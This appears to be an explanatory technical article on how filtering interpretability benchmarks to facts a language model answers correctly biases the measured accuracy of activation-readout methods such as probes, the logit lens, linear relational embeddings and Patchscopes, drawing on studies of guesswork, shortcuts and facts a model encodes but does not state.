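# Filtering interpretability benchmarks to facts a model gets right, and how this biases the measured accuracy of readout methods

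## What a readout benchmark measures and why its facts are filtered

A large language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers that the user never sees. Interpretability researchers develop methods for extracting information from these numbers. To test such a method, they need cases where they already know the right answer, and facts about the world provide many. If a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, a good method should recover "Paris" from the numbers the model produces while processing the word "France". A readout benchmark is a list of such facts with a rule for scoring the answers. It measures accuracy, the share of facts that the method recovers.

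Before scoring a readout method, researchers usually prompt the model with each fact on the list and keep only those it completes correctly. There is a sound reason for this filtering, but it changes what the accuracy figure means, because the figure then covers only facts the model gets right.

### Activations and fact triplets

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes one vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's hidden representation, or activation. Each layer also uses the activations of earlier tokens, so the vector for "States" in "United States" comes to carry information about the country as well as the word. Researchers therefore usually take the activation of a name's last token.

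Benchmarks store facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). The object is the target answer. The most relevant dataset here comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023). It has more than 10,000 facts under 47 relations, and each relation has a template that turns a subject into a prompt, such as "Miles Davis plays the".

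### Methods for reading out a fact

The most familiar readout method is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. To read out currencies, an evaluator collects activations for many country names, labels each with the right currency, fits a classifier such as a logistic regression, and tests it on countries left out of the training. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probes to studies of linguistic structure, which tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. A probe needs labelled examples and can only return currencies that appear in them.

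Vocabulary projection needs no training. In its last step a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step to an activation $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h).$$

For the fragment "Bill Bradley was a", it shows which next word the model favours at each layer. This view is limited because an activation can also carry facts that are not about to become the next word, such as that Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

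Linear relational embeddings deal with this by fitting a separate function to each relation. Hernandez and colleagues approximate the route from a subject's activation $\mathbf{s}$ to the answer as

$$\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s}) = \beta W_r \mathbf{s} + b_r,$$

where $W_r$ and $b_r$ belong to the relation $r$. They obtain both from the derivative of the model's own computation, averaged over eight example facts. The constant $\beta$ corrects a slope that otherwise comes out too shallow. Feeding the result into the model's output step gives a readout for one attribute: the "plays sport" version applied to Bradley's name looks for a sport, and the "attended university" version looks for a university.

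A patching readout uses a model to express the content of an activation in words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a general form of this family of methods, a single configuration of which is called a Patchscope. A blog post with the same title (Caciularu and Ghandeharioun, 2024) uses US currency as an example. The model first processes a passage that mentions the United States, and the evaluator copies the activation of "States" at some source layer. The model then processes a second prompt, "The official currency of x", and the evaluator overwrites the activation of "x" at a chosen target layer with the copied vector. The readout succeeds if the text the model goes on to generate contains "dollar". *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which the activation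 of "Spain" is copied into a prompt about a country's largest city and the correct output contains "Madrid".

The general form also allows two different models and a mapping between their activations. The logit lens is the special case in which the mapping leaves the activation unchanged and the target layer is the last one. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the patch keep computing and can add information of their own. A success therefore shows that the model can get from the activation to the answer, but not that the activation contained the whole answer.

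Newer methods train the reading model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentQA as a method in which the reading model receives the activations of all the input tokens and learns to answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models on a wider mix of tasks to explain their own activations. Methods that don't train the reading model remain a standard point of comparison. For example, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) includes an adapted Patchscope among its baselines.

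### The case for filtering

The Hernandez dataset includes 298 facts about company chief executives. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter open model on which Hernandez and colleagues ran their main experiments, gives the right name for only about 90 of them when prompted. Suppose a probe recovers 80 names, all among those 90. Its accuracy is 27% over all 298 companies, but about 89% over the companies GPT-J gets right. A readout makes no error when it fails to find a fact the model never learned, yet the accuracy over all 298 companies counts about 200 such failures as errors.

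A correctness filter keeps only the facts the model answers correctly, and is meant to answer that objection. Hernandez and colleagues apply one throughout. For GPT-J, it leaves 4,652 of their 9,696 factual triplets and 219 of their 374 commonsense triplets.

The filter makes a readout's failures informative. On the chief-executive relation, none of the linear readouts that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's prediction more than 6% of the time. GPT-J had correctly named every executive left after filtering, so the low scores could not be due to the model not knowing the names. The researchers concluded that the model retrieves these names in some more complicated, non-linear way. Without the filter, the same scores would not have supported that conclusion, because GPT-J might not have known the names.

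It is also unclear what a readout should return for facts the model gets wrong. If a model has learned the wrong currency for a country, a faithful readout should return that wrong currency, but scoring against the truth would count that answer as an error. Hernandez and colleagues score their linear readouts against the model's own prediction instead. On filtered facts, the model's prediction matches the truth, so both ways of scoring give the same result.

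Filtering can also isolate one stage of a longer process. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether patching corrects a model's answers to two-step questions, such as who is the chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic. They generated 1,104 questions and kept the 46 for which the model could handle each step alone, so that any failure would come from combining the steps. These 46 questions suit that purpose well, but they are weak evidence about two-step questions in general.

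### The filtering pipeline in *Patchscopes*

The attribute-extraction experiment in *Patchscopes* is a useful example, partly because other researchers have built on it. Li and colleagues, for example, reuse six of its tasks and its method for checking answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues prepared the data for GPT-J as follows.

1. They took 33 relations from the Hernandez dataset, 25 of them factual (country and currency, product and company) and 8 commonsense (the colour of a fruit's inside, the job that a tool does).
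2. They wrote each fact's relation and subject as a prompt and let GPT-J continue it for up to 20 tokens. They kept the fact if the object appeared anywhere in the continuation. The limit of 20 was a compromise between computing cost and the fact that fluent text often reaches the answer only after a few other words.
3. For each fact they sampled five passages that mention the subject from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and cut each passage to a window of at most 20 tokens around the subject. The activations come from these passages. The subject therefore appears in an arbitrary context and not in a question about the fact.
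4. They dropped every task (every relation, that is) with fewer than 15 datapoints, so that the probe they used for comparison would have enough to train on.

Twelve tasks remained, five commonsense and seven factual, with 1,453 datapoints in total. The Patchscope beat the probe by a significant margin in six of them. Its output was counted as correct if any target layer produced the answer.

The appendix to *Patchscopes* equates a datapoint with a triplet, so 1,453 is most likely a number of facts. This fits the source dataset, where Hernandez and colleagues, using their own correctness test, count about 1,390 facts that GPT-J gets right across the same 12 relations. Other counts use a different unit. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun give 83 source prompts for country currency, a relation with only 30 facts, so they must be counting passages. Li and colleagues list 128 examples for the same relation.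 Sample sizes from these works can't be compared without checking which unit each one uses. Five passages about Japan are also much weaker evidence than passages about five different countries.

If the 1,453 are facts, we can estimate coverage, the share of the original facts that were kept. The 12 remaining relations began with 2,756 facts in the Hernandez dataset, so a little over half were kept. All 33 relations together began with roughly 10,000, so the coverage of the whole pipeline is about 15%. The correctness filter accounts for only part of this loss. Dropping whole tasks also removes facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and sampling passages may too, since a subject that doesn't appear in WikiText-103 has no passage to sample.

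### Three accuracies

Take one model, one readout method at one source layer, and the list of facts as it stood before any filtering. Draw a fact from the list at random. Three events matter:

- $E$: the model encodes the fact, meaning that its parameters store it, whether or not the model states it when asked.
- $S$: the fact passes the correctness filter.
- $R$: the readout method returns the right object.

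An evaluator can observe $S$ and $R$ directly, but $E$ is harder to observe because nobody can simply look up a fact in a model's parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) propose a behavioural test for $E$. They give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to the object and have it either complete the sentence or answer a direct question, eight times. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in at least one of the two formats. It counts as known only if the model passes the same threshold on all four of a set of questions, which vary the wording and also reverse the direction by asking for the subject given the object.

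A typical correctness filter uses one prompt and one continuation. It gives the model less help than the test for encoding and is less demanding than the test for knowledge, so it measures neither encoding nor knowledge. Failing the filter is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the model holds the correct answer but gives it such a low probability that the usual decoding, which always takes the most likely token, never produces it.

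The three events give three accuracies. $P(R)$ is the share of all the original facts that the method reads out. $P(R \mid S)$ is the share among facts that passed the filter, which papers with a correctness filter report. $P(R \mid E)$ is the share among facts that the model has stored. Readers usually take the published number to be $P(R \mid E)$, because they want to know how much of a model's knowledge the method can recover. The wording of the papers makes this mistake easy. The main text of *Patchscopes* describes the filter as a check on GPT-J's continuation, while its appendix describes it as keeping the samples that the model "correctly encodes".

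An exact identity connects the reported figure with the accuracy over the whole list:

$$P(R) = P(R \mid S)\,P(S) + P(R \mid \neg S)\,P(\neg S).$$

Here $\neg S$ means the fact failed the filter, and $P(S)$ is the coverage if the correctness filter is the only filter. The identity holds for any filter and any readout because every fact either passes or fails. An invented example with 100 facts shows how much the three accuracies can differ.

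| Facts | Number | Read out correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded, pass the filter | 45 | 36 |
| Encoded, fail the filter | 15 | 6 |
| Not encoded, pass the filter | 5 | 3 |
| Not encoded, fail the filter | 35 | 2 |

The method reads out 39 of the 50 facts that pass the filter, so the paper reports $P(R \mid S) = 0.78$. It reads out 42 of the 60 encoded facts, so $P(R \mid E) = 0.70$, and 47 of all 100 facts, so $P(R) = 0.47$. The identity gives the same value for $P(R)$: $0.78 \times 0.50 + 0.16 \times 0.50 = 0.47$.

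A reader of the paper sees only the 0.78, and would need the coverage of 0.50 to work out that $P(R)$ lies between 0.39, if the method fails on all the discarded facts, and 0.89, if it succeeds on all of them. The evaluator still has the discarded facts and their correct answers, so can measure $P(R \mid \neg S)$ by running the readout on them, with no new labelling. The result would need some interpretation, because the score alone does not distinguish facts the model had stored but did not state from facts it had never stored. In the table, the method recovers six discarded facts of the first kind and two of the second.

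No identity of this kind takes the evaluator from $P(R \mid S)$ to $P(R \mid E)$, because $E$ is not directly observable. The two are equal if the filter passes exactly the encoded facts. They are also equal under a weaker pair of conditions:

$$P(E \mid S) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(R \mid E, S) = P(R \mid E, \neg S).$$

The left-hand condition is that every fact that passes is really encoded, so that no lucky guess gets through. It turns $P(R \mid S)$ into $P(R \mid E, S)$. The right-hand condition is that, among encoded facts, the method does equally well on those the model states and those it does not, which turns $P(R \mid E, S)$ into $P(R \mid E)$. The filter may then miss many encoded facts without doing any harm, because the ones it keeps are a fair sample of the rest as far as the readout is concerned. (If both conditions fail, the errors could still cancel by accident, but nobody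 should count on that.)

The invented example meets neither condition. Five facts pass the filter without being encoded, and the method succeeds on 80% of the encoded facts that pass but only 40% of those that fail.

One reason to doubt the right-hand condition for a patching readout is that the filter and the readout use similar prompts. In the *Patchscopes* experiment, the filter prompt is the relation followed by the subject, and the target prompt is the relation followed by a placeholder that receives the subject's activation. The same model generates up to 20 tokens in both cases. If GPT-J cannot complete "The official currency of" correctly when given a country's written name, it will probably do no better when a single vector replaces the name. Even among encoded facts, those that pass the filter are therefore more likely to be read out correctly, which pushes the reported $P(R \mid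 S)$ above $P(R \mid E)$.

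## Keeping only correct answers, and the guesses and shortcuts that pass

Before running a correctness filter, an evaluator has to choose a prompt and a scoring rule, and these choices affect which facts pass. A fact can also pass without the model recalling it, because the model can reach the right answer by guessing or by following a cue in the prompt or the subject's name.

### How the test works

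The evaluator chooses a template, the number of solved examples to place before it, and how much of the answer has to match. Hernandez and colleagues give GPT-J eight examples. To test whether it knows an athlete's sport, they list eight other athletes with their sports and end the prompt with the new athlete's name and "plays the sport of". The examples make GPT-J more likely to name a sport than to continue in some other plausible way. For their readout scores, they compare only the first token of the object, so "University" counts as correct for any university whose name starts with that word.

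The main filter of Ghandeharioun and colleagues uses no examples and searches a 20-token continuation for the whole object. They have a second version for target prompts that contain examples. After reading a list of examples, a model may answer and then add new items to the list, so they cut the text where a new item begins and search only what comes before. Otherwise a fact could pass because its object appeared in an item about something else.

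The choice of examples can greatly change how many facts pass the filter. Hernandez and colleagues ran the test 24 times for each relation, with a different set of eight examples each time. GPT-J gave the right playing position for 243 of 952 athletes on average, with a standard deviation of 94. A run one standard deviation below the average would keep 149 of these facts, and a run one above would keep 337. For stars and their constellations, the average was 276 and the standard deviation was only 3.

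One possible explanation is that the examples suggest which answers are likely. If most of the eight athletes are goalkeepers, GPT-J may answer "goalkeeper" more often for athletes it knows little about, while its answers for famous athletes stay the same. A large spread would then be a sign of guessing. But the examples could also teach GPT-J the expected wording, such as whether to write "guard" or "point guard", and the pass counts can't separate the two explanations.

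These counts appear to leave out the eight facts used as examples. GPT-J gets 16 of 24 capital cities right in every run, which is 67% of the full set but most likely all 16 of the facts that were tested. The difference is negligible in relations with hundreds of facts.

### Names the model takes for someone else

The filter is meant to remove facts the model never learned, but it can also remove facts whose subject the model misidentifies. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*, call this problem reference competition. They built a readout that estimates how a model would continue a name followed by "is known for", and applied it to the open model OLMo-3-7B. The Hernandez dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the readout's top token was "whistlebl", which fits a law firm called Thommessen that is known for digital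 whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computer-controlled machine tools.

If an activation represents the law firm, a faithful readout will return facts about the law firm, which shouldn't be counted as a readout error. The filter removes the benchmark fact only if the confusion also makes the model's answer wrong. The model may still answer correctly, because a template like "By profession, Rolf Thommessen is a" shows that the answer is a job, and a few actors among the examples could be enough to produce the correct answer, "actor". Rohweder and colleagues scored every fact in each relation without a correctness filter, so their results don't show how many confusions a filter would catch.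 They recommend checking which entity the model associates with each name and counting misidentified subjects separately from failed readouts.

Newer models also confuse names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models on slightly altered names of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the altered name for the public figure in 66% of cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 95%. This helps when a user has mistyped a name, but in a benchmark it can lead a model to mistake an obscure subject for a famous person with a similar name.

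Even when a fact passes the filter, the model's first few layers can represent the wrong entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the activation of "Will Smith" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, another open model, into a prompt that asks for a description. The model described the Smithsonian museums when the activation came from the first layer, a rock band when it came from the second, and the actor when it came from the third. A correctness filter tests only the model's final output, so it can't remove these early errors. They probably lower the accuracies in the attribute-extraction experiment a little, since each accuracy is averaged over all source layers.

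### How filtering changes the mix of facts

Overall, 48% of the factual triplets pass the filter for GPT-J, but the rate differs widely between relations. The table below shows the three relations whose share of the facts grows most after filtering and the three whose share shrinks most, calculated from the average counts that Hernandez and colleagues report.

| Relation | Facts | Pass rate | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
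|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark and continent | 947 | 84% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| Person and native language | 919 | 78% | 9.5% | 15.5% |
| Landmark and country | 836 | 68% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Person and father | 991 | 21% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Person and mother | 994 | 18% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| Person and occupation | 821 | 16% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Parents' names fall from about 20% of the facts to about 8%. The top three relations in the table rise from 28% to 45%. (Other models would produce a different mix: LLaMA-13B, for example, gets about 613 of the mothers right.)

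This change alone can raise measured accuracy. Suppose a readout recovers 10% of parents' names and 60% of all other facts, and within each group does equally well on facts that pass the filter and those that fail. Its accuracy is about 50% on the original list and about 56% on the filtered list, although the readout is no better at any relation.

The filter also favours relations where guessing is easy. Rohweder and colleagues counted how many subjects in the same dataset share each answer. Each continent is the answer for 189 landmarks on average, so the 947 landmarks have only about five different answers. For parents the average is close to one, so almost every person has a different answer.

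Reporting each relation separately, as *Patchscopes* does for its 12 tasks, accounts for changes in the mix of relations but not for changes within a relation. For example, the requirement in *Patchscopes* for source passages from WikiText-103 favours well-known subjects, which may also be easier to read out. In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the names of 200 very popular and 200 very unpopular entities into a prompt that asks for a description. The descriptions of the unpopular entities matched Wikipedia's much less closely.

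The passages also bring back the problem of ambiguous names. A passage containing the word "Jordan" may be about a basketball player, even if GPT-J correctly named the country's currency during filtering.

### Correct answers without recall

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may have responded to a Swedish-sounding name. A correctness filter keeps the prediction in both cases. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method for telling such cases apart. It uses three criteria to sort predictions into four scenarios.

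The first criterion is whether the model is completing a fact. The prompt must give a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be the right type of thing, such as a place after "was born in". Otherwise, the scenario is generic language modelling.

The second is confidence, which the researchers measure by rewording the prompt. They class a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it is in the top three for only one. Predictions that reach the top three for two to four wordings go into neither group.

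The third criterion separates heuristics recall from exact fact recall. The researchers look for three cues:

- **Lexical overlap:** the answer is part of the subject's name. GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, says that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".
- **Name bias:** the model gives the same answer when the prompt asks only where the name is common.
- **Prompt bias:** the model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

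They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact. They treat facts about subjects that score below 1,000 as unlikely to be memorised, because earlier research found a strong link between popularity and memorisation.

They used these criteria to build separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The factual examples cover seven relations, such as place of birth and citizenship.

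| Scenario | Where the examples come from | Example for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real subjects with few page views; the answer appears for one wording only | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects; the answer appears for at least five wordings and matches one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
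| Exact fact recall | Real subjects with many page views; the answer is correct, appears for at least five wordings and matches no cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

Few facts meet the standard for exact recall. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers found 1,322 suitable prompts, but these cover only 191 different facts.

Saynova and colleagues then examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly in CounterFact, a 2022 dataset of factual prompts. Researchers have often used these prompts as examples of facts the model knows. The study found that 510 of them may rest on heuristics, with 335 showing prompt bias, 155 name bias, and 20 both. For instance, "MacApp, a product created by" leads to "Apple", and "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" leads to "Italy". Of the 1,209 prompts, 365 have subjects with low popularity, and 172 of these are also among the 510. About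 478 facts have a popular subject and no detected cue, so at most around 40% of the "known" facts clearly look like exact recall.

A separate test supports the prompt-bias results. The researchers added noise to the vectors that represent the subject's name and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell less for prompts with signs of prompt bias (correlation −0.41). In 22 cases, the noise made the answer more likely. Some prompts almost give the answer away, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice". Eight contain the word "not", so they ask for the opposite of the fact.

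The 510 is a rough number. A cue shows that a model could have used a heuristic, but GPT-2 XL may have memorised that Giuseppe Angeli is Italian. The tests also miss some heuristics. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects that matched none of the three cues. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The researchers couldn't check for guesswork either, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact.

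Two-step questions allow further shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* In a subject-object shortcut, the model links two names that often appear together, regardless of what the question asks. In a relation-object shortcut, it gives an answer that is common for that type of question, whatever the subject. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to shortcuts.

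Their own dataset excludes every question whose subject and answer appear together in any of 4.8 billion documents, and their scoring removes questions the model may be able to answer without seeing the subject. Of the remaining questions, the best models answered over 80% correctly when the middle step was a country but only about 6% when it was a year, even though they answered the question about each single fact correctly.

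Shortcuts are a concern for the 46 two-step questions in *Patchscopes*. In 33 of them, the first step goes from a food to its country, and the second asks for something like the country's capital or language. A model could connect sushi with Tokyo directly, without going through Japan. Checking that the model knows each step separately doesn't rule this out.

### What happens inside the model in each scenario

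The difference between guessed and recalled answers matters little for interpretability research unless the two come from different internal processes. Saynova and colleagues used two established methods to test whether the processes differ.

In causal tracing, the researcher adds noise to the subject's word vectors, which makes the answer less likely, then restores one original activation at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. For exact recall, the largest effect came from restoring middle-layer MLP sublayers, which process each token separately, at the subject's last token. This agrees with the common view that these sublayers store facts. For heuristics, no position stood out. For guesswork and generic language modelling, the late layers at the prompt's last token had the largest effect.

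The researchers also ran causal tracing on a mix of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristic and 330 guesswork examples. The averaged result looked like exact recall, although two-thirds of the examples did not show that pattern on their own. Averaging over filtered facts can therefore seem to confirm a recall mechanism that operates in only a minority of them.

The other method, information flow analysis, blocks the final position of the prompt from using information at other positions. Blocking the subject reduced the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic language modelling. It had little effect for heuristics and made prompt-biased answers more likely. Blocking the other words in early layers had an effect of about 50% for guesswork, about 20% for heuristics and between 15% and 45% for exact recall.

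A small neural network could identify the scenario from the causal-tracing results with 72% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. All the heuristics examples use invented names and all the exact-recall examples use popular subjects, so some of the difference between them could come from how familiar the name is rather than how the model reaches its answer.

These results matter for readout methods because most of these methods use the activation of the subject's last token. That position is important when the model recalls a fact, but much less important when the model follows a cue in the prompt.

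### How guesses affect the accuracy figure

Divide the facts that pass the filter into two groups: those the model recalled, and those it answered by guesswork or heuristics. Let $g$ be the share in the second group, and let $a_{\text{recalled}}$ and $a_{\text{guessed}}$ be the readout's accuracy on each. Every passing fact is in exactly one group, so the filtered accuracy is a weighted average:

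$$P(R \mid S) = (1-g)\,a_{\text{recalled}} + g\,a_{\text{guessed}}.$$

Subtracting $a_{\text{recalled}}$ from both sides gives the error in using the filtered accuracy as a measure of how well the method reads out recalled facts:

$$P(R \mid S) - a_{\text{recalled}} = g\,(a_{\text{guessed}} - a_{\text{recalled}}).$$

The error can raise or lower the measured accuracy. In a patching readout, the target prompt contains the relation, so a prompt cue that produced the right answer during filtering may produce it again, regardless of which activation the evaluator inserts. A probe can succeed on guessed facts by learning to associate Italian-sounding names with Italy. Both effects raise $a_{\text{guessed}}$. But if the model produced its guess in late layers at the end of the prompt, the subject's activation may not contain the answer, in which case $a_{\text{guessed}}$ will be low.

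The CounterFact results give $g = 510/1{,}209 \approx 0.42$. With this value, a readout that recovers 50% of recalled facts and 90% of guessed ones has a filtered accuracy of

$$0.58 \times 0.50 + 0.42 \times 0.90 \approx 0.67,$$

which is 17 percentage points too high as a measure of recalled facts. A readout that recovers 80% of recalled facts and 30% of guessed ones scores 0.59, which is 21 points too low. The second method is much better at reading out recalled facts, yet it has the lower score.

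An evaluator who knows only $g$ and the filtered accuracy can still set limits on $a_{\text{recalled}}$, the figure most readers care about, but those limits can be wide. With $g$ at 0.42, suppose the filtered accuracy is 60%. If the readout succeeded on every guessed fact, its accuracy on recalled facts would be $(0.60 - 0.42)/0.58$, or 31%. If it failed on nearly every guessed fact, its accuracy on recalled facts could be 100%.

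The value 0.42 is an estimate for one old model and one dataset, and it depends on what counts as a guess. If only facts with both a cue and an unpopular subject count as guesses, the share is 172 of 1,209, or 14%. If facts with either one count, it is 703, or 58%. With a share of 14%, a filtered accuracy of 60% would mean that accuracy on recalled facts is between 53% and 70%.

A filter probably lets through far fewer guesses if it uses a stricter test and questions whose answers are hard to guess. Calderon and colleagues applied their four-question test for knowledge to facts of this kind. In fewer than 0.5% of cases across their 13 models, a model knew a fact by this test, without step-by-step reasoning, but did not encode it. This result doesn't directly estimate $g$, because a model can encode a fact and still use a heuristic to answer. It also doesn't apply to a filter with one prompt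 and one answer. But it suggests that 0.42 is not a fixed feature of language models.

Relations with few possible answers let more guesses through. Suppose a model recalls a share $u$ of the facts in a relation and picks at random from $k$ equally likely answers for the rest. Then

$$g = \frac{(1-u)/k}{u + (1-u)/k}.$$

If the model recalls half the facts, $g$ is about 17% with five possible answers and 0.2% with 500. The relation between landmarks and continents has the highest pass rate in the table above and only about five possible answers. Its true $g$ could be higher than this formula gives, because a landmark's name often gives a clue to its location.

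## Facts that a model encodes but fails to state

A correctness filter tests whether a model states a fact, so it can discard facts that the model encodes but does not state. A readout would be most useful for these facts, because it could recover the right answer from the activations when the model gives a wrong one. If a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, recovering "Canberra" from its activations may help explain how the model works, but the answer is already in the output.

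How much a filter loses in this way depends on how common such facts are, and on whether readout methods can recover them.

### Baiting a model into a false answer

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a readout can recover a fact while the model is stating a falsehood. Their attribute lens uses their linear readout for one relation to rank every token in the vocabulary. They wrote two kinds of prompt to elicit false answers from GPT-J. One states a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then starts the sentence a third time for the model to complete. The other states it once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They ran 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example).

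| Prompt and method | Right answer ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood repeated, GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood repeated, attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat, GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

A correctness filter that used the repeated-falsehood prompts would keep about 240 of the 11,891 cases. The lens ranks the right answer first in about 6,400 cases, so the filter would discard more than 6,000 of the lens's successes.

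No evaluator would filter facts with misleading prompts like these. An ordinary filter would have kept the facts that Hernandez and colleagues tested, because they chose ones that GPT-J states correctly without the misleading text. Their test shows that a readout can recover a fact when a misleading prompt keeps the model from stating it, but not that a readout can recover facts the model fails to state under a neutral prompt.

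When the prompt repeated the falsehood, the right answer still ranked second in GPT-J's output in about 31% of cases, so anyone who can see the probabilities of several tokens could find some of these facts without looking at activations.

### How often models fail to recall what they encode

Calderon and colleagues measured the gap between encoding and recall without misleading the model. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested 13 models and graded more than four million answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can produce it in its original context, and as known if the model correctly answers all four test questions about it, direct and reverse. For example, a direct question asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

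GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without first generating intermediate text ("thinking"), they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them. (The paper's results section gives 26% to 34%.) With thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

Most readout research uses smaller models, because outside researchers need access to the activations. WikiProfile includes four open Gemma 3 models. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. As the models grew, more of their errors came from recall. The share of facts that a Gemma model encoded but could not recall without thinking peaked at 40%. A filter therefore mostly discards facts that a small model never stored, but many of the facts it discards for a larger model may be in that model's parameters.

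These figures overstate the loss from a typical filter, which asks one question in one direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when asked direct questions, so a filter that uses only direct questions would discard about 17% of them. On reverse questions, it recalled 74%. But when Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine, so the lower recall doesn't mean that the model lacks the reverse link.

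The facts that Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall are disproportionately obscure. The model encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the obscure ones. A filter that kept only recalled facts would discard about 15% of the encoded popular facts and 37% of the encoded obscure ones.

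Accuracy on the filtered facts may overstate a readout method's accuracy on all the facts a model encodes. Obscure facts are more likely to fail the filter, and the *Patchscopes* experiment with popular and unpopular entities suggests that they are also harder to read out. If so, the filter removes more of the difficult cases than of the easy ones.

To build WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues started with about 5,000 candidate facts and dropped any fact that had an ambiguous question, which removed more than half. This filter doesn't depend on whether the tested model answers correctly, so it doesn't favour expressed facts. But the percentages describe clear, checkable facts from an encyclopedia. The test may also slightly overcount encoded facts, because a model that reads around 100 words of context can sometimes infer the answer. The researchers tried to limit this by excluding guessable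 facts and measuring encoding with the model's thinking turned off.

### Comparing what activations and outputs reveal

Calderon and colleagues looked only at what models write. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared outputs with activations directly. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be any method that uses the model to score an answer. Then

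$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

This is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A value of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The full definition averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording to save computing time.

The definition applies to both external and internal scores. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, a version adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). To compute P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of "correct". For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and a proposed answer. If the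 internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score, they say that the model has hidden knowledge.

In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four are wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.761 to "BMW" and 0.012 to "Volvo", so the generation probability ranks only three pairs correctly. P(True) ranks five correctly and the probe ranks all eight, but $K$ measures only this order. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six answers, including both correct ones.

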